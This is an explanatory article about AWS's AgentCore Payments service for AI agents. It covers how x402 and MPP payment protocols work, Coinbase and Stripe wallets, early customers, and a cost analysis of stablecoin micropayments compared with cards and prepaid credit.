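# Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Payments, the AWS service that lets AI agents pay

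## What AWS launched on May 7, 2026

On May 7, 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the branch of Amazon that rents computing power and software to other organizations, announced a preview of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Payments. The service lets AI agents buy data, software functions, web articles and the work of other agents on the internet while they work, usually for less than a dollar at a time. Two payment companies, Coinbase and Stripe, supply the wallets the agents pay from. AWS announced the preview in a short notice and a longer blog post that share the main title *Agents that transact* (2026).

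An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as calling services, to complete a task. For example, an agent asked to compare two companies might look up several sources, run calculations and write the result to a file. AgentCore is the AWS platform for building and running agents. It has parts for identity, memory, web browsing and running code, and it works with language models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. AgentCore Payments is another part of the platform.

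Much of what an agent can buy comes through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or work from another. A weather company's API, for instance, might take the name of a city and return a forecast. Other purchases go through an MCP server, which offers tools to agents through a common connection standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to AWS's documentation, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, an agent could also rent storage for the length of a task, or send each question to whichever AI model suits it best and pay that model's provider for the amount of text processed.

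The payments agents make through the service are mostly micropayments, which are less than about a dollar and often a fraction of a cent. Card payments tend to carry a fixed fee, which makes them poorly suited to such small sums, so AgentCore Payments uses stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. The service mostly uses USDC, a stablecoin worth one US dollar. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain without a bank in charge, records who owns which tokens. A wallet is the software and secret cryptographic keys that let its owner move tokens on that ledger. AWS said at launch that the agent's user can fill the wallet with stablecoins or with ordinary money from a debit card, and must authorize the agent to use it before the agent can pay for anything.

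### The problem AWS set out to solve

Preethi CN, the director of AgentCore, said in a launch-day interview, theCUBE's *AgentCore on AWS* (2026), that agents can reason and act but stop when they reach a paid service because they have no way to pay. A person then has to open an account with the provider, obtain an API key (a secret code that identifies the customer) and arrange billing, and has to do this for each provider the task uses. CN said the work could take months and require deep expertise in payments.

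"Stops" may be too strong. On the same day, CN told the AWS Financial Services Symposium in New York that agents without a way to pay "fall back to stale or incomplete answers", according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* (2026). That could well be worse for the person waiting on the answer, who would notice if the agent halted but might not notice if it carried on with last month's free figures.

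AWS's standard illustration is a financial research agent, and AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026), a post from May 27, works the case through with prices. An analyst asks the agent to analyze Amazon's stock and compare it with industry benchmarks. The agent needs three paid sources:

- a financial data API, at $0.50 per query
- a supply chain analytics vendor, at $1.20 per report
- a benchmark database, at $0.80 per dataset

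The application running the agent has already set a budget of $10.00. Each seller answers the agent's first request with a demand for payment. AgentCore Payments checks the price against the remaining budget, gets a signature from the wallet and gives the agent a payment proof, which the agent sends to the seller with a second request. The agent gets all three sources for $2.50 without any action by the analyst.

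These prices are high for micropayments, and one of them is above a dollar. AWS gives $0.30 as an example of a fixed card fee, which would be irritating on an 80-cent dataset but would not rule out the sale. The argument about fees is stronger when a request costs a tenth of a cent. In this example, the analyst's firm mainly avoids having to open three accounts to answer one question.

The example also assumes that all three sellers accept x402, an open protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025, in which a server asks for payment with the HTTP status code 402. The agent still can't buy from a publisher that sells only monthly subscriptions through an ordinary sign-up page. The service replaces a separate account for each seller with a single arrangement that covers every seller using a supported protocol, but the developer still needs credentials from Coinbase or Stripe, and somebody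 still has to put money in the wallet.

### What Coinbase and Stripe supply

A developer who turns on AgentCore Payments chooses a wallet from either Coinbase, best known as a cryptocurrency exchange, or Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses. The trade publication TechInformed noted that Stripe's wallet comes from Privy, a wallet company Stripe acquired in 2025.

Coinbase has the larger role. Besides offering a wallet, it developed x402, the only protocol the preview supported. It also provides what CN called payment facilitation, which means checking a signed x402 payment for the seller and submitting it to the blockchain. Coinbase also runs the x402 Bazaar, a catalogue of services that accept x402 payments. AWS made the Bazaar available to agents as an MCP server and said it had more than 10,000 endpoints, which are addresses where programs can send requests. An agent can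 therefore look for a seller in the middle of a task, and its developer doesn't have to choose every supplier in advance.

Stripe described Privy as providing "the wallet infrastructure and payment rails" alongside Coinbase. Payment rails are the systems that carry money from payer to payee. CN, speaking to theCUBE, credited Stripe with the wallet and Coinbase with both the wallet and the facilitation. Her account seems to describe the preview better, because even an agent with a Privy wallet paid through Coinbase's protocol. Stripe had a rival protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), written with the blockchain company Tempo, but AWS did not yet support it. AWS said that it and Stripe were working toward payments in ordinary currency.

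The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, had already announced an x402 Foundation in April 2026 to oversee the protocol. TechInformed listed AWS, Coinbase and Stripe among the foundation's supporters, along with Google, Microsoft, Visa and Mastercard.

AWS supplies the layer between the agent and the wallet. This layer stores the developer's credentials for the wallet provider, reads the seller's payment request, applies the spending limit, requests the signature and logs each payment. Developers can write all of this themselves, and some had, but AWS offered to run it for them on the platform where their agents already ran.

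### From preview to general availability

AWS launched the service as a preview, a release that customers can try while AWS may still change how it works. The preview ran in four AWS regions, or data center locations: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Sydney. On August 18, AWS declared the service generally available, meaning ready for customers' live products. The notice, *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), listed several additions.

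One addition was support for MPP, Stripe and Tempo's protocol, which let agents pay sellers that had adopted it. In the blog post that accompanied the notice, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, AWS promised developers that they would not have to write any additional code to support MPP.

AWS also added a second way of setting a price under x402. The preview had supported only the "exact" scheme, in which the agent signs for a fixed price in advance. Under the "upto" scheme, the agent signs for a maximum and the seller takes the actual cost once it is known. This matters most for sellers of AI models, who charge by the amount of text and can't know how long an answer will be until the model has written it.

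Setup became quicker for developers who choose Coinbase. During the preview, they had to get keys from Coinbase's developer site and copy them into AgentCore. A new option, Quick Create, generates the credentials in the AWS console. According to AWS's online marketplace, AWS also bills these developers for the Coinbase wallet through their existing AWS account. Developers who choose Privy still have to get their credentials from Privy.

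In August, AWS also replaced the Bazaar listing with a curated catalogue. AWS said its criteria were social proof (signs that other people use a service), availability, and the quality and detail of each description. AWS had already called the Bazaar "curated" in May, when it had over 10,000 endpoints, so the change looks like an admission that the first version had let in too much.

On November 29, AWS announced an extension of AgentCore Payments to ordinary shopping checkout. CN had already described agents in May that would book flights, reserve hotels and complete purchases for customers. The extension is a considerable step because the sellers in the preview had built their services for machines, while online shops are designed for people.

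### Whether it was the first

AWS called its launch "the first managed payment capabilities purpose-built for autonomous agents" and repeated the claim in a weekly roundup on May 11 (AWS, 2026). News reports mostly attributed the claim to the company. One of these, The Block's *AWS taps Coinbase and Stripe to power USDC payments for AI agents*, also mentioned that several other projects had launched recently.

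At least one older product gives good reason to doubt the claim. Skyfire, a San Francisco startup, announced what it called the "world's first payment network" for fully autonomous transactions by AI agents on August 21, 2024, according to Financial IT's *Introducing Skyfire* (2024). That was more than twenty months before AWS's preview. VentureBeat's *Skyfire launches to let autonomous AI agents spend money on your behalf* described a service much like AWS's. A developer or user gave the agent a fixed sum, from a bank or in stablecoins, and set a hard limit on its spending, while Skyfire recorded the transactions and took a cut of each one. Skyfire's wallets also converted the money to USDC, according to The Paypers' *Skyfire's new platform allows autonomous payments for AI agents*. The network left beta in 2025, according to Finextra's *Skyfire payments network for AI agents exits beta*.

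Skyfire operated wallets, limits and records on its customers' behalf, which most people would call a managed service. AWS could reply that it uses "managed" for a service that covers the whole course of a payment, from wallet access to monitoring, within the platform that runs the agent. Skyfire was a separate network to which developers connected agents they ran elsewhere. The Paypers made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. In *AWS launches AgentCore payments with Stripe and Coinbase*, it called the launch the first time that a major cloud platform had built cryptocurrency micropayments directly into its developer tools.

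### The first users

The launch post named Cox Automotive, Thomson Reuters and the PGA TOUR as customers of the AgentCore platform, but AWS did not say that they had tried the payment feature. Warner Bros. Discovery was "actively exploring" new approaches to payments. Its executive vice president Mit Majithia described possible experiments in which viewers could buy live sports and major releases through an agent, which suggests the company was interested more as a seller than as a buyer. LexisNexis and National Australia Bank, which CN mentioned to theCUBE, were also at the exploratory stage.

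Heurist AI is a startup whose agent does financial research. Its founder, JW Wang, said at launch that Heurist was already using AgentCore Payments to buy market data, news and measures of social sentiment within a budget the customer sets. AWS's September customer story, *How Heurist Finance built an AI-native investment workbench on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes the finished product, which serves individual investors. In its example, a user asks how the day's PCE release (a US inflation figure) affects their portfolio. The agent loads the user's holdings, pays a data provider for economists' consensus forecast, calculates the effect and returns an answer with a chart. If a data purchase would exceed the spending cap for that run, the agent tells the user and suggests alternatives.

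Heurist's reason for paying per query is more persuasive than the scenario of an agent stuck at a paywall. No single vendor sells all the data its product needs, and a company with few users can't easily justify annual contracts with several. Paying per query lets its costs grow with its audience. Heurist also estimates that AgentCore saved it roughly 80% of the engineering that an in-house system would have needed. That figure covers identity, memory and the isolated environment for running code as well as payments, so it's hard to tell how much the payment service saves by itself. The estimate also comes from a story that Wang wrote with two AWS employees.

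By August AWS could name more companies that had put the service to work:

- SpreadX, whose product Incarna pays for the use of AI models through an intermediary, BlockRun
- Elsa AI, which like Heurist buys data for financial research
- Anchor Browser, which runs web browsers for agents and had integrated the service so that its customers' agents could get past paywalls
- Travala, a travel company, which had built the service into its MCP servers so that people can book hotels from a chat with an assistant such as Claude

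AWS did not give the number of payments or the amounts for any of them. Travala differs from the others because a hotel night costs far more than a database query. Its customers were booking rooms this way three months before AWS announced the checkout extension.

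## How an x402 payment works

The x402 protocol is named after a status code in HTTP, the rules that browsers and other programs use to request pages and data from web servers. A server begins each reply with a status code, such as 200 if the request succeeded, 404 if the server can't find the page, or 402 for "Payment Required". Code 402 was almost unused for decades before x402.

### From request to settlement

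x402's *Facilitator*, a page of the protocol's documentation, lists the messages that pass between buyer and seller. AWS's *Process a payment*, a guide for developers, covers the buyer's side. Put together, a purchase at a fixed price goes as follows:

1. The agent requests something from the seller's server, such as a market report.
2. The server replies with status code 402 and a header, which is a labelled field attached to a web message. The header contains the price, the token, the blockchain network, the payee's wallet address and a time limit. A seller can offer several options, such as the same price on two networks.
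3. Software on the agent's side picks an option and calls ProcessPayment, a function of AgentCore Payments. The call includes the seller's terms and identifies the payment instrument (the wallet) and the payment session (a period with an expiry time and, optionally, a spending limit).
4. AgentCore Payments checks the limit and instructs Coinbase or Privy to sign the payment. It returns the signed authorization, or payment proof.
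5. The agent repeats its original request with the payment proof in a header.
6. The seller's server checks the proof, or asks a facilitator to check it.
7. If the proof is valid, the server does the work.
8. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, waits for confirmation and reports the outcome.
9. The server sends the agent the report, along with a header that contains the details of the settlement.

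AWS supplies a plugin for Strands Agents, an open-source framework for building agents, that intercepts the 402 reply, makes the ProcessPayment call and sends the second request, so the language model doesn't have to manage these steps. Automatic payment is on by default, but a developer can turn it off to add human approval or some other check before each payment.

AWS handles only the buyer's side of the exchange. It enforces the spending limit, obtains the signature and, for developers who use the plugin, sends the second request. The seller sets the price, chooses the facilitator, does the work and decides whether to deliver the result. *AgentCore payments*, a guide by the wallet company Privy, therefore overstates AgentCore's role when it credits the service with "the entire payment lifecycle".

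In this sequence, the seller does the work before it is paid and sends the agent the result after the payment settles. If settlement fails, the seller has run a database query without being paid, and its server is supposed to send another 402 reply instead of the report.

The seller can do without a facilitator if it runs its own connection to the blockchain. A facilitator is mainly a convenience, since a seller that uses one doesn't need any blockchain software. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites and supports x402, uses a public facilitator run by Coinbase in its examples. Other companies run facilitators on networks including Solana, Polygon and Avalanche.

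For a fixed-price payment on an Ethereum-compatible network, the version 2 specification of x402 gives the facilitator six things to check:

- the signature is genuine
- the wallet holds enough of the token
- the amount covers the price
- the authorization is within its validity period
- its details match the seller's terms
- a simulated transfer succeeds

No money moves during these checks. The seller's server requests the checks and the settlement separately, so a payment can pass the checks and still fail to settle.

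### AWS's ten-cent example

AWS's guide includes a sample ProcessPayment call. These are the seller's terms in it:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| scheme | exact | The price is fixed in advance |
| network | eip155:84532 | Base Sepolia, a test network |
| amount | 100000 | $0.10 |
| asset | a contract address | USDC |
| payTo | a wallet address | The payee |
| maxTimeoutSeconds | 300 | Five minutes to complete the payment |

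The amount is in the token's smallest unit. USDC has six decimal places, so a dollar is 1,000,000 units and ten cents is 100,000. A developer who mistook the units for cents would read a ten-cent charge as $1,000.

The network field identifies the blockchain by number. Base, a low-fee blockchain that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, is 8453. Base Sepolia, the copy of Base that developers use for testing, is 84532. AWS's example uses Base Sepolia, where tokens have no value, so a developer who runs it spends no real money on the ten-cent payment.

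AgentCore Payments returns the payment proof with the status PROOF_GENERATED, which means that the wallet provider has signed the payment. The payment hasn't settled yet. The seller hasn't seen the proof, and the USDC is still in the wallet. If the agent crashed before sending its second request, the authorization would expire and no money would move.

AWS's *ProcessPayment*, the technical reference for the function, lists PROOF_GENERATED as the only possible status, with none for settlement or delivery. To find out whether the seller took the money, an application has to check the settlement details in the seller's final reply. These include the transaction's identifier, which the application can use to look up the transaction on the blockchain.

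### What the signature covers

On Ethereum and similar networks, people ordinarily move tokens by submitting a transaction and paying gas, the fee for recording it, in the network's own currency. An agent that holds only USDC can't pay that fee. x402 therefore uses EIP-3009, also known as ERC-3009, a standard that USDC follows. *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) proposes that a token's owner sign a message instead of submitting a transaction. Anyone who has the message can then submit it to the token's contract, the program on the blockchain that tracks balances. Whoever submits the message pays the gas. In an x402 payment this is normally the facilitator, so the buyer needs only USDC.

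The signed message has six fields:

- the payer's wallet address
- the payee's wallet address
- the amount
- the time from which the authorization is valid
- the time at which it expires
- a nonce, which is a random number that works only once

The signature also works for only one token contract on one network, so nobody can reuse a Base Sepolia test payment on Base.

If anyone changes a field after signing, the signature no longer matches and the contract rejects the transfer. A dishonest facilitator therefore can't raise the price or send the money to itself, although it could withhold the payment until it expires. This is why the facilitator can process the payment without holding the buyer's funds.

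After a transfer goes through, the contract marks its nonce as used and rejects any second attempt. Kim and colleagues chose random nonces because sequential ones make simultaneous payments awkward. Payment five would fail if it reached the blockchain before payment four, which would often happen to an agent that buys three reports at the same moment.

The validity period is usually short. In the x402 specification's example, the authorization lasts 65 seconds. EIP-3009 also describes an optional way to cancel an unused authorization, but the wallet's owner would have little time to do so.

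None of the six fields identifies the purchase. The message that carries the authorization to the seller also includes the report's URL, but the wallet doesn't sign that part. The signature can therefore show that the wallet's key authorized a payment of ten cents to a particular address, but not what the agent was supposed to get for it.

EIP-3009 doesn't apply on Solana, the other main network for these payments, because Solana isn't Ethereum-compatible. The buyer instead signs an actual Solana transaction that contains a transfer instruction and names another account as the payer of the network fee. The seller specifies that account in its 402 reply, so here too the buyer doesn't pay the fee.

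This arrangement exposes the facilitator to more risk because its own account pays the fee for a transaction written by a buyer it doesn't know. The x402 specification requires the facilitator to check that the transaction follows a strict layout, that the fee-paying account doesn't appear in any of the instructions, and that the buyer hasn't set an excessive price for processing. The amount must also exactly match the seller's price, whereas on Ethereum-compatible networks it may be higher.

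A Solana transaction has no EIP-3009 nonce either. It expires after about a minute, and x402's standard software keeps a short-term record of payments so that a buyer can't use the same one twice. Developers are likely to encounter Solana, because AWS's plugin prefers Solana and Base by default for their low fees.

### Fixed and variable prices

x402's *Payment Schemes* illustrates the fixed-price "exact" scheme with a weather service that charges 1000 of USDC's smallest units, or $0.001. The agent signs for that amount and the seller receives all of it.

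In Base's example of "upto" pricing, the buyer authorizes a maximum of $0.10, the work costs $0.04, and the seller takes only that amount. The remaining $0.06 stays in the buyer's wallet, so the seller has nothing to refund.

EIP-3009 can't support this, because the amount is part of the signed message and the seller can't lower it afterward. Coinbase's developer reference *CdpPaymentScheme* explains that upto uses Permit2 instead. Permit2 is a separate contract that can move any amount up to the one the buyer signed for. It has its own single-use numbers and deadlines, so an authorization that the seller never uses expires safely, as Polygon's *Per inference billing* points out. The scheme works only on Ethereum-compatible networks, so an agent with all its money on Solana can't use it.

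The maximum limits what the buyer can be charged, but the seller still measures the usage. If the work in Base's example had come to two cents, the signature would still have allowed the seller to take four, or the full ten. Base tells sellers to decide in advance what they will charge for failures, timeouts and partial work, but the protocol doesn't enforce those decisions. A buyer who wants to know the price beforehand is better off with the exact scheme, where the seller offers it.

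x402 has a third scheme, batch-settlement, for agents that buy from the same seller again and again. The buyer deposits tokens in an escrow contract, which holds them for the two parties. With each request, the buyer signs a voucher for the running total, and the seller later collects many charges at once. The notice in which AWS announced general availability mentioned upto but not batch-settlement.

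### What changed in version 2

Developers may come across two versions of x402. Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025), in *Introducing x402 V2*, announced the second on December 11, 2025, about seven months after the first. The basic exchange stayed the same, but many of the labels changed:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's terms | Body of the 402 reply | PAYMENT-REQUIRED header |
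| Payment proof | X-PAYMENT header | PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header |
| Settlement details | X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE header | PAYMENT-RESPONSE header |
| Base's test network | base-sepolia | eip155:84532 |
| Price field | maxAmountRequired | amount |

Moving the seller's terms into a header frees the body of the reply for other uses, such as a page for human visitors. The new price field is also clearer. In a version 1 example from AWS, a "premium AI joke generation" service has a maxAmountRequired of 5000, or half a cent. The word "max" is misleading because the scheme is exact, so half a cent is the price.

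The new network names follow a common format that covers many blockchains and could also cover bank transfers. The specification suggests "ach:us" for the American system and "sepa:eu" for the European one. Someone would have to build a facilitator for bank transfers before agents could pay that way through x402.

Version 2 also introduced extensions, optional features that developers can add without rewriting the protocol. One lets facilitators find and index paid services automatically, which helps keep catalogues like the x402 Bazaar up to date. Reppel and colleagues also laid the groundwork for letting buyers prove they control a wallet that has already paid, so they don't have to pay again for the same thing.

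According to the *Migration Guide*, a seller that moves to version 2 of x402 can still accept payments from version 1 buyers.

### The Machine Payments Protocol

MPP, the protocol from Stripe and Tempo, also starts with a 402 reply. Its *Protocol overview* calls the seller's terms a "challenge" and the buyer's answer a "credential". If the credential is valid, the server sends the result, usually with a receipt that acknowledges the payment but isn't evidence of the result's quality.

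Up to this point, the two protocols differ mostly in vocabulary and in where they put the payment information. MPP uses the headers that websites already use for logins, while x402 defines its own. They differ more importantly in the kinds of payment they allow and in what the buyer commits to by answering.

MPP isn't limited to blockchain payments, since a seller can take stablecoins on Tempo's network or card payments through Stripe. MPP lists both methods as in production. Each method has its own rules for checking and settling payments, so MPP has no single equivalent of x402's facilitator. x402's specification also allows for ordinary currency, but all the payment schemes it describes in detail transfer tokens.

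MPP also has three types of payment. A "charge" is a single payment, and a "subscription" is a fixed recurring payment. In a "session", the agent authorizes a budget once and then signs a voucher for each request. Only the net amount goes to the blockchain at the end, according to *How agents pay for things with Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*, a blog post by Apify, which sells web automation tools. This is similar to x402's batch-settlement. Either would let an agent send the same seller a thousand small requests without making a thousand separate transfers.

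MPP can also tie a payment more closely to a request. Suppose an agent submits a 10-page document for translation and gets a price. x402's EIP-3009 signature alone doesn't link the payment to those 10 pages. An MPP server can add a digest, a short code calculated from the content of the request, to its challenge. If the agent then sends a different document with its credential, the digest won't match. The feature is optional and mainly protects the seller from having to do a different job for the quoted price.

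Each challenge also has its own identifier, and the sample challenge in MPP's *Challenges* includes an expiry time. A server must reject a credential for a challenge that has already been used. If a buyer reuses a Tempo payment, the server replies with status code 403 ("forbidden") instead of another 402, because software that pays automatically might treat a second 402 as a new bill and pay twice.

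### What AWS's interface hides

A developer who wanted to support all of this directly would have to write code for two versions of x402, at least two pricing schemes, two families of blockchain, MPP, and the separate systems of Coinbase and Privy. AWS provides a single function, ProcessPayment, that handles all of them. It takes the seller's terms, converts them into the right kind of transaction for the network, gets the signature from the right wallet provider, and returns a proof in the form the seller expects.

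The plugin leaves the developer very little to do. Strands Agents' *Amazon AgentCore Payments* describes automatic handling of both x402 versions. If a payment fails, the plugin interrupts the agent and passes the reason to the application, which can supply another wallet or session and try again. A developer who calls ProcessPayment directly has to read the 402 reply, pass on the terms, attach the proof to a new request and send it.

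Developers who call the function directly must also specify a payment type, either CRYPTO_X402 or MPP, and provide a different input for each. AWS promised that MPP would need no extra code, but presumably meant this for developers who let a plugin handle these details. AWS also promised access to "any MPP-compatible service", but AgentCore's wallets pay in stablecoins, so it's hard to see how this includes sellers that take only cards.

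ProcessPayment itself returns status code 402 when a customer exceeds its AWS service quota. Software that calls ProcessPayment directly would misread this error if it treats every 402 as a seller's request for payment.

The interface lets developers ignore the difference between Base and Solana for most purposes, but they still have to decide what the agent should do when it sends a valid payment proof and receives nothing from the seller.

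### Who governs x402

On July 14, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Coinbase had finished handing over x402 and that the x402 Foundation, which it had first announced in April, was now operating. The foundation maintains the specification, while wallet providers, facilitators and blockchain networks still process payments.

The foundation started work with 40 members. The 17 in the top tier include AWS, Coinbase, Stripe, Cloudflare, Circle, Google, Shopify, Visa, Mastercard and American Express. Microsoft expressed support in April, according to the Linux Foundation, but it isn't on the July list. The Linux Foundation gave no reason.

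Membership gives AWS a say in a protocol its product depends on, alongside the two companies that supply its wallets. It also means Coinbase can't formally change x402 by itself, although the company still runs a leading facilitator and the catalogue of sellers, and will probably keep considerable practical influence.

In April, Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two competing standards for payments between machines. Stripe is a top-tier member of the x402 Foundation and also co-wrote MPP, a competing standard. MPP's core specification is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

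## What a very small payment costs

AWS's case for stablecoins is that card fees make purchases of a few cents uneconomic. The $0.30 fixed fee in AWS's example is 60 times the price of a $0.005 API call, so a thousand calls would incur $300 in fees for $5 of service.

Actual card prices are close to AWS's example. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI agents that earn and spend money online, gives Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments as 2.9% plus $0.30. The seller pays this fee, so it would lose more than 29 cents on every half-cent call. Stripe wouldn't process a charge that small, because its minimum in US dollars is $0.50, according to its *Supported currencies*. Stripe set the minimum so that its fee doesn't exceed the charge, but the fee on a 50-cent charge is still about 31 cents.

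The claim holds for payments of a few cents, but it weakens quickly as prices rise. Stripe's standard fee falls to 10% of the price at about $4.20 and to 5% at a little over $14. The sellers of the three sources that the research agent bought for $2.50 would have paid about $0.97 in card fees. That is a large share of the sale, but they could raise their prices to cover it.

### What a stablecoin payment costs

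A stablecoin payment has more separate charges than a card payment, and different parties pay them. These were the main ones for a fixed-price payment on Base in late 2026:

| Charge | Price | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | About $0.0007 | Facilitator |
| Coinbase's facilitator | 1,000 transactions free each month, then $0.001 each | Seller |
| Coinbase wallet | 5,000 operations free each month, then $0.005 each | Developer |
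| Privy wallet | 50,000 signatures free each month, then $0.01 each plus a $2,000 base fee | Developer |
| AgentCore Payments | No charge | Nobody |
| Turning dollars into USDC | Varies | Usually the user |

Gas has attracted the most attention, partly because anyone can look it up on the blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 136,708,672 x402 settlements on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, and estimates that facilitators would have paid about $355,583 in gas for them. That works out to roughly $0.0026 per settlement.

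That estimate is based on only 39 transactions, all from a June day when gas cost more than in the busiest months. When Ling and colleagues used 612 transactions spread across months and facilitators, the estimated total fell to $142,996, or about $0.001 per settlement. The lower figure is probably closer to what facilitators spent.

Gas has since become cheaper. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the gas cost of an ordinary x402 transfer on Base at $0.00072 in November 2026. The median payment in its May to November sample was $0.0055, so gas comes to about 13% of a typical payment.

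Recording a payment of $0.001, such as the one for a weather forecast in x402's documentation, would cost 72% of the payment's value at the November price and 2.6 times its value at the $0.0026 average. The facilitator pays the gas, so the buyer and seller don't see this cost directly.

The seller may pay the facilitator, however. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* lists the fee as $0.001 per transaction after the first 1,000 each month, with no charge for checking payments. PayAI, a rival facilitator, charges the same after 10,000 free settlements, according to its *Facilitator Pricing*. Once the weather service has used up its free allowance at either company, the fee equals what it earns from each forecast.

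Sellers that take stablecoins through Stripe can't charge half a cent, because the minimum is 0.01 USDC, according to Stripe's *Machine payments*.

### The price of a signature

The largest charge on a very small payment is for the wallet. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* states that AWS adds no fee of its own to these payments, but the developer pays the wallet provider's price each time the agent calls ProcessPayment. Coinbase's wallet price list, *Pricing*, sets this at $0.005 after the free allowance. Signing a half-cent payment therefore costs as much as the payment itself. Since AWS counts calls to ProcessPayment rather than settlements, the developer presumably pays the wallet fee even if the seller never takes the money.

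Privy is cheaper for small applications but can be much more expensive for larger ones. Its free allowance is ten times Coinbase's, but customers who exceed that allowance pay a $2,000 monthly base fee, according to Privy's *Pricing that scales with your business*. A developer whose agents make 60,000 payments in a month would owe Privy $2,100 or Coinbase $275. Large customers can negotiate, and Privy advertises prices as low as $0.001 per signature. Privy also charges applications with 500 or more active users a month.

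AWS illustrates its prices with a financial firm whose 200 agents make 270,000 payments in a month. Coinbase's wallet fees come to $1,350, plus $1 to create the wallets. AWS puts the firm's spending on data at $675,000, which looks like a mistake, because the formula AWS gives, an average of $2.50 for every three payments, comes to $225,000.

The wallet fees are only 0.6% of even the smaller figure because the firm's average payment is 83 cents. If its agents made the same number of half-cent payments, the firm would spend $1,350 on data and another $1,350 on signatures.

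Filling the wallet with USDC may also cost money. Coinbase's *Pricing*, a general list on the company's main website, advertises "no fee USDC onramping" (buying USDC with ordinary money), but the small print says that the service is free for developers and that "exchange fees apply for users".

Any such fee applies to each top-up, not to each purchase. If Stripe's standard card rate applied, the fee on a $20 top-up would be $0.88, or about $0.0002 per call when spread over 4,000 half-cent calls.

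Once the free allowances run out, paying for a half-cent call in stablecoins through a Coinbase wallet and facilitator costs $0.006 in fees, excluding top-ups, which is more than the price of the call. The developer pays $0.005 and the seller pays $0.001. Card payment fees would be about 50 times as high.

### How long the gas subsidy can last

The subsidy may already have ended for sellers past the free allowance. The dominant facilitator on Base, presumably Coinbase, charged nothing per settlement until it introduced a fee on January 1, 2026. Ling and colleagues found that daily settlements fell by about 684,000 that day. Several large operators also shut down fleets of wallets within days, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

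Coinbase had good reason to start charging. Its gas subsidy was meant to attract customers, but Ling and colleagues estimated that a small number of operators, mostly moving money among linked wallets, accounted for $240,943 of the $355,583 in gas.

At November's gas price, a $0.001 fee leaves Coinbase about $0.0003 for its other costs, which include screening payments for sanctioned addresses. A rise in the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, could easily erase that margin, because facilitators on Base pay gas in ether. Ether was worth about $1,819 when You and colleagues made their calculation, but it had been as high as $4,349 during the period Ling and colleagues studied. At $4,349, the same transfer would cost about $0.0017 in gas, and Coinbase would have to raise its fee or lose money on each transfer.

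Coinbase could probably afford the loss at the present scale, since even the higher gas estimate averages only about $1,270 a day. The loss would become a problem if the technology were widely used. *Bajillion* (O'Grady and Policharla, 2026) reports that Cloudflare alone serves more than 81 million web requests per second. If 1% of those requests carried a payment at November's gas price, the gas would cost about $50 million a day, which no facilitator would pay for long.

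A cheaper network would help. The organization behind the Stellar blockchain puts the network's fees at about $0.00001, and Stellar has a facilitator that covers them. Recording fewer transactions would also help. Under x402's batch-settlement scheme, a seller can collect thousands of payments in one transaction and pay Coinbase's $0.001 fee only once.

O'Grady and Policharla propose going further with a clearing system like the ones card networks use. An operator approves payments as they happen and periodically records only the net amounts on the blockchain. The operator can't take more than a buyer has signed for, but it can leave out a payment it promised to a seller. If the seller proves this, the system halts and everyone can withdraw their recorded balances, but the seller doesn't recover the missing payment. Each seller must therefore decide how much to risk in unrecorded payments.

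When a developer uses AgentCore with a Coinbase wallet, Coinbase charges for each signature, and the agent has to sign for each request even if payments are batched or moved to a cheaper network. Those changes would therefore save the developer little, because the wallet fee matters more than the price of gas.

### Why not pay once a month?

A buyer can also avoid card fees by making fewer card payments. Someone who expects to make a thousand half-cent calls can buy $5 of credit from the seller. A subscription or a monthly bill that covers several sellers has the same effect. The table compares the payment fees on those thousand calls, leaving out the cost of buying USDC.

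| Method | Fees on $5 of service |
|---|---|
| 1,000 card payments at $0.30 each | $300.00 |
| 1,000 Coinbase stablecoin payments, after free allowances | $6.00 |
| One $5 card payment for prepaid credit | $0.45 |
| 1,000 Coinbase stablecoin payments, within free allowances | $0.00 |

The card total is also hypothetical, because Stripe's minimum charge is $0.50. The realistic options are stablecoins and prepaid credit, and prepaid credit is much cheaper once the free allowances run out.

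AWS's billing supports this objection. AWS sells web searches to agents at $7 per 1,000, or 0.7 cents each, and calls to its AgentCore Gateway at $0.005 per 1,000. It meters this usage and charges for it on the customer's ordinary monthly bill, without a wallet or a blockchain. Coinbase's half-cent wallet charges go on the same bill, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments quick start*. AWS and Coinbase evidently don't think each half-cent charge needs its own payment.

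The record of earlier micropayments is another reason for caution. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on crypto and AI, says they have repeatedly failed to catch on, even after cryptocurrencies lowered the cost of sending money. It attributes this to the effort of deciding whether each small purchase is worthwhile, which people avoid by buying in larger bundles. Agents could remove much of that effort, but if it was the main obstacle, an agent drawing on prepaid credit would remove it just as well as one making very small payments.

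The best reply is that every alternative depends on an arrangement made beforehand. Prepaid credit and subscriptions require the buyer to have an account with the seller. A consolidated bill requires an intermediary that both sides have joined. AWS, for example, can bill for Coinbase's wallets only because Coinbase has a listing on AWS's marketplace. With x402, an agent can buy from a seller it has just found, without an account, subscription or API key, as Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* points out.

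Deposits matter most when an agent buys only once from each of many sellers. Suppose it buys a 50-cent report from each of 20 sellers. The reports cost $10, but if every seller required a $5 deposit, the user would have to deposit $100 and open 20 accounts. Monthly billing would avoid the deposits, but the sellers or an intermediary would have to trust an unfamiliar customer to pay.

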